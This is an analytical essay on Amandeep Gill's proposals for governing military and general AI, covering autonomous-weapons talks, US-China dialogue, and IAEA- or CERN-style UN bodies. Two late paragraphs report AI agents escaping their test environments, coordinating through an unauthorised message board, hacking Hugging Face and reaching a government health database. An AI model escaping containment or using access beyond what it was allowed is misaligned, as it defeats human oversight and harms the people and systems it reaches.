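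The last of these proposals is about speed. A missile on high alert can launch within minutes of an order, so a leader who receives a false warning may have to decide whether to launch before anyone discovers the mistake. De-alerting means adding steps that make a launch slower. Gill co-authored a 2009 report on de-alerting, and in 2020 he asked for the same "gift of time" with autonomous weapons. The phrase comes from the title of a 1998 book by Jonathan Schell, who argued for abolishing nuclear weapons. Gill wants states to identify and avoid situations in which fighting moves too fast for people to supervise the machines or understand the information they provide.

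However, speed is much of what attracts militaries to AI, as Gill says at the start of the same essay. A country with missile submarines can wait before it retaliates, because some of its weapons will survive an attack. A ship facing a swarm of drones may not have time for a person to approve every shot. Countries can also slow a missile launch through physical changes, such as storing warheads separately, which other countries might be able to confirm. A pause in software is only a setting that its owner can switch off at the start of a war.

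### Eight years without binding rules

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who testified at the first Geneva meetings in 2014, objected in the Carnegie Council interview with Gill that the talks had produced no binding limits. He was also impatient with their pace, since militaries can deploy these technologies quickly and reforming them afterwards becomes almost impossible.

Gill said that "you get what you can and then you build on top of that". He thought going straight to a treaty would have taken a long time and might have produced a common denominator without much meaning, whereas shared principles can influence designers earlier. He mentioned an exercise by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, which found militaries referring to the principles a couple of years later. This shows that the militaries had read the principles, but not that they had changed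 a weapon. Gill admitted that the only check on compliance is the weapons reviews that some countries carry out, and he warned that people would tire of principles if nobody put them into practice.

Gill had hoped that the CCW's 2021 review conference would adopt his wider scheme. Five years later, the parties were still arguing about whether to negotiate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules and had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. This was firmer than the flexible mix of norms Gill had preferred in 2021, before becoming envoy.

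The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the final night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

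Løvold's account appeared on a site run by Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and it relies partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting. But ABC News reports the same outcome, with a target date of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably.

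The outcome counts against Gill's expectation that principles would lead to firmer obligations. The 2017 consensus may even have helped opponents resist such obligations, since a government can say that humanitarian law already applies and that nothing else is necessary. Løvold reports that in 2026 delegations were still debating whether a new instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". But a demand for a treaty in 2018 would have faced the same consensus rule and probably the same objections from Russia, so it is hard to argue that Gill's approach prevented one.

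Løvold thinks states serious about binding rules should now pursue them outside the CCW. Campaigners did this with landmines in the 1990s and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. States could negotiate a similar treaty on autonomous weapons without waiting for Russia, and it could set a standard, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale.

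### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken some steps that resemble Gill's confidence-building proposals, though there is no sign that he played a part in them. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI decision support apart from nuclear forces, because an AI system that filters warning data or ranks a president's options may do much to shape the decision even if a human makes it. The statement also included no way to check whether either country complies.

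The second step came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese version refers simply to AI. The difference seems to be only in wording, because "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

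An incident channel is useful once something has gone wrong. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, for example, Washington could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Beijing could judge that explanation more easily if its officials already knew how the United States tests and supervises its AI systems. The dialogue could provide some of that knowledge if the two governments discuss their own failures, as Gill recommends, as well as the general risks of AI. Gill also advises including people from outside government, which would help because a company would often be the first to know that its system had caused an incident.

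## The atomic energy agency as a model for a UN body on AI

Unlike the talks between Washington and Beijing, a UN agency could include every country, and in 2023 several prominent people suggested modelling one on the IAEA. That May, leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. TIME's *How the U.N. Plans to Shape the Future of AI* reports that in June Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

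Gill also supported a new UN agency and thought the right time to create it would be the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders due in September 2024. But he told TIME that, having studied the IAEA's history, he did not believe there was "a cut and paste". If the risk grew, he added, "you could accordion in the international control", by which he seems to have meant that governments could start with a modest body and expand its powers later. Neither he nor Guterres could create such a body. According to Fox News' *UN tech chief discusses AI advisory group, possible watchdog agency*, the UN could set up an advisory committee by itself, but only the member states could create a watchdog.

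### How the IAEA's powers grew

Gill did not say which part of the IAEA's history he had in mind, but the growth of its inspections illustrates the accordion well. The agency's 1957 statute let it inspect nuclear projects that it had helped supply or that governments had asked it to cover, so a country could accept inspectors at one reactor and run another without them. Its first inspection rules, from 1961, applied only to reactors below 100 megawatts.

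The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of this gap. From 1970, countries that joined it without nuclear weapons had to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that followed the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, let inspectors visit places where a country had declared no nuclear material.

Governments had to agree to each expansion, and they can reverse it. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran, which had been applying it provisionally, stopped in 2021. The IAEA cannot punish a country that cheats. Its board reports the violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

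The history also shows two problems with Gill's idea. First, the protocol came forty years after the statute, and only after inspectors had missed a weapons programme. An AI agency that waited for a similar failure might get its powers too late. Second, IAEA inspections mainly restrain countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they have volunteered. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the most advanced systems, so the IAEA offers little precedent for the hardest part of the job.

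### A research body like CERN

In his interview with TIME, Gill mentioned a July 2023 paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities and non-profit groups. It described four kinds of international body, only one of them an inspectorate. That one would set standards and monitor compliance, like the IAEA. Another would build expert consensus, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. A third would spread access to beneficial AI, much as the alliance Gavi does for vaccines. The fourth would conduct joint research on AI safety, on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where countries share particle accelerators.

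Gill said the choice belonged to the UN's advisory body, which had yet to meet, but he described the joint research effort as a "classic kind of international collaboration problem" in which a UN agency might play a role. Governments can accept a laboratory more easily than an inspectorate, because they can join it without opening their own facilities to inspectors.

Nabil (2023), in *Letter to the UN Secretary-General's Tech Envoy*, pointed out that politicians were using "global AI agency" for institutions that do quite different jobs. He thought a group of like-minded countries, or a consortium of companies and universities, would probably run a CERN for AI better than the UN would, because a few countries and firms hold most of the expertise and computing power. This objection is fairly strong for safety research, because researchers would need access to the companies' best models, and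 companies would probably hesitate to give it to a laboratory open to every government.

Gill has since made a different argument for pooling effort. Shortly before India's AI summit in February 2026, he told NDTV, in *AI Reshaping Jobs. It Needs Rules, Not Panic*, that countries had no need to develop the same model fifty times over, given the energy this would use. This argument supports sharing models but does not require a joint laboratory.

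### Objections to a UN agency

Aki Enkenberg, who worked on digital cooperation at Finland's foreign ministry, thought existing UN bodies could do much of the work. The advisory body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency. Enkenberg told TIME that this was hasty because nobody had analysed what the existing bodies lacked. Gill denied that the wording favoured a new agency. Nabil broadly agreed with Enkenberg, and argued that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development raise separate problems that one regulator would handle badly. He wanted the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, to do more on AI standards.

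According to GeekWire's *UN digital envoy warns AI influence is concentrated* (2026), Gill later called for a "horizontal platform" where all 193 countries can discuss AI together, because earlier discussions took place in separate bodies with narrow mandates. This is a good reason to create a common forum, since the same model can be used to write software, advise soldiers and tutor children, but a weaker reason to create a new regulator.

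Other critics doubted that powerful countries would cooperate. The United States and China would have to let inspectors into their most advanced laboratories to prevent harms that had not yet happened. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that cooperation on dangerous technologies was at a "30-year low", and that it might take a serious AI incident to change this. He suggested that, until then, countries set up a body that required very little of its members and could support closer cooperation later. Gill agreed, and made his remark about the accordion in this context.

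Robert Trager, a specialist in international governance, helped write a proposal for a less intrusive body. An International AI Organization would certify whether a country's own regulators met agreed standards, so it would not have to monitor individual companies. Other countries would enforce the standards by refusing to sell chips to any country that failed and by closing their markets to its AI companies. Trager thought powerful states were more likely to accept this arrangement. The plan would still depend on the United States and China taking part, because a country with a large market and its own chips could withstand exclusion.

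Trager also said that the UN was not the only possible forum, and Drexel thought agreements between two countries or a small group might work better than "clunky, slow" global cooperation. Peltz (2023) interviewed Gill for the Associated Press in *The UN's tech policy chief is optimistic about AI* and asked him what the UN could add. Gill cited its inclusiveness, its record of managing nuclear and other technologies, and its authority. Governments that have signed human rights treaties, for example, already have duties that apply when an AI system harms people.

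Small groups have moved faster on some things. By late November 2026, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, a French-led declaration on AI security, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron wanted to make market access conditional on accepting its principles, which resembles the enforcement in Trager's plan. But small groups leave people out, as Gill had told Carnegie Council. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI had never taken part in any discussion of the subject.

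Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that Russia opposed "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Gill cannot overcome this objection in principle by designing a better agency, and his public statements have since moved somewhat towards Russia's position. In May 2026, according to GeekWire, he described AI governance as a "sovereign decision" and said that the UN would not tell countries how to regulate AI.

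### The institutions that governments created

The High-level Advisory Body on AI began work in October 2023. Gill's office helped shortlist candidates from more than 2,000 nominations, and Guterres chose the members. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for a year. They could study the options and make recommendations, but no government had to follow them.

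Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 with seven proposals: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building countries' capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. The advisers did not propose an agency, but discussed one separately as something governments might need if the risks became more serious, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. This is close to Gill's accordion. It also supports his claim that the terms of reference had not settled the answer in advance, though Enkenberg seems to have been right about the agency.

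Later that month, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus at the Summit of the Future. Gill had hoped the summit would produce an agency. The Compact instead committed governments politically to a scientific panel and a global dialogue. It is not a treaty and has no inspectors. Gill called it a "landmark agreement", according to The Tribune's *UN tech envoy Amandeep Singh Gill calls for inclusive, unified global AI*.

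The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue without a vote in August 2025, but the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointment of the panel's 40 members in February 2026, according to Cheney's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (2026). The panel is modeled on the IPCC. Its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, and China and the United States have only two members each. Gill called the panel an "early warning system" that would counter both hype and fear, according to ThePrint's *AI both 'idiot' and 'savant', can replace human experts with virtual workers* (2026).

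The panel can collect evidence and publish warnings. In September 2026 it described how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This gave governments a common account of the incident. But the panel had no power to enter OpenAI's facilities or order the company to stop a test.

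Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'* that Gill told the meeting AI was too consequential for a few to shape. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Governments can use the dialogue to compare policies and find common positions, but it cannot make them adopt any. Its timetable also looks much like that of the annual forums Gill criticised in 2021.

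By September, Drexel's condition had arguably been met. Hugging Face had been attacked, and Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI agent gained access to a government database of health statistics. The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The incidents did not persuade Washington to accept an international regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An incident may have to do much more damage to change the American position, or it may push Washington towards direct arrangements with Beijing.

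At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Such oversight would go well beyond what the panel and the dialogue can do. The framework is just a request for now, and Guterres's successor will have to pursue it because he leaves office at the end of December.

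He returned to the nuclear comparison the next day at the Security Council, saying that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). This differs from his 2023 comparison, because national regulators license nuclear power plants and can shut them down, whereas IAEA inspectors check on governments. Licensing may be more practical for AI, because each government would supervise the companies on its own territory. But it would not reassure a rival country that suspected the government and its companies of working together.

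### Gill's position in 2025 and 2026

Gill still uses nuclear history, but mainly as a warning against delay. In July 2024 he recalled the London disarmament talks of the mid-1950s. He thinks the superpowers missed a chance there to prevent an arms race, and took emergency measures only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He wanted governments to establish "some habits of working together" on AI before a similar scare (TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*). That warning is in tension with the idea of expanding control only once the risk has grown. Governments could act on both by starting with a modest body, but only if they can strengthen it quickly, and the panel and the dialogue have no inspectors to build on.

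In 2025 and 2026 he talked much more about the panel, the dialogue and help for poorer countries than about an agency. In April 2025 he asked for a global framework that "supports national sovereignty" as well as cooperation. In early 2026 he told NDTV that the world was not yet ready for an AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and described the UN's method as "not a top-down approach". He also promoted Guterres's proposal for a $3 billion fund to provide computing power, data and training to 80 or 90 countries. Such help could give countries a reason to take part, as the IAEA's help with peaceful nuclear technology does.

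Gill was firmer on autonomous weapons. He cited Guterres's call for a ban and told NDTV that weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human involvement "should be avoided". He was supporting a legal limit on one use of AI, which does not imply that he wants similar limits on AI in general.

His underlying view seems to have changed less than his immediate goal. In May 2026 he still called AI a "relatively minor risk" that could become a "systemic risk", which is consistent with building up control gradually. But in September, Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats. If Gill now agrees, his 2023 argument would support expanding international control. His preference for looser arrangements may also partly reflect his job, since a UN envoy can hardly campaign for an agency that the United States and Russia oppose.
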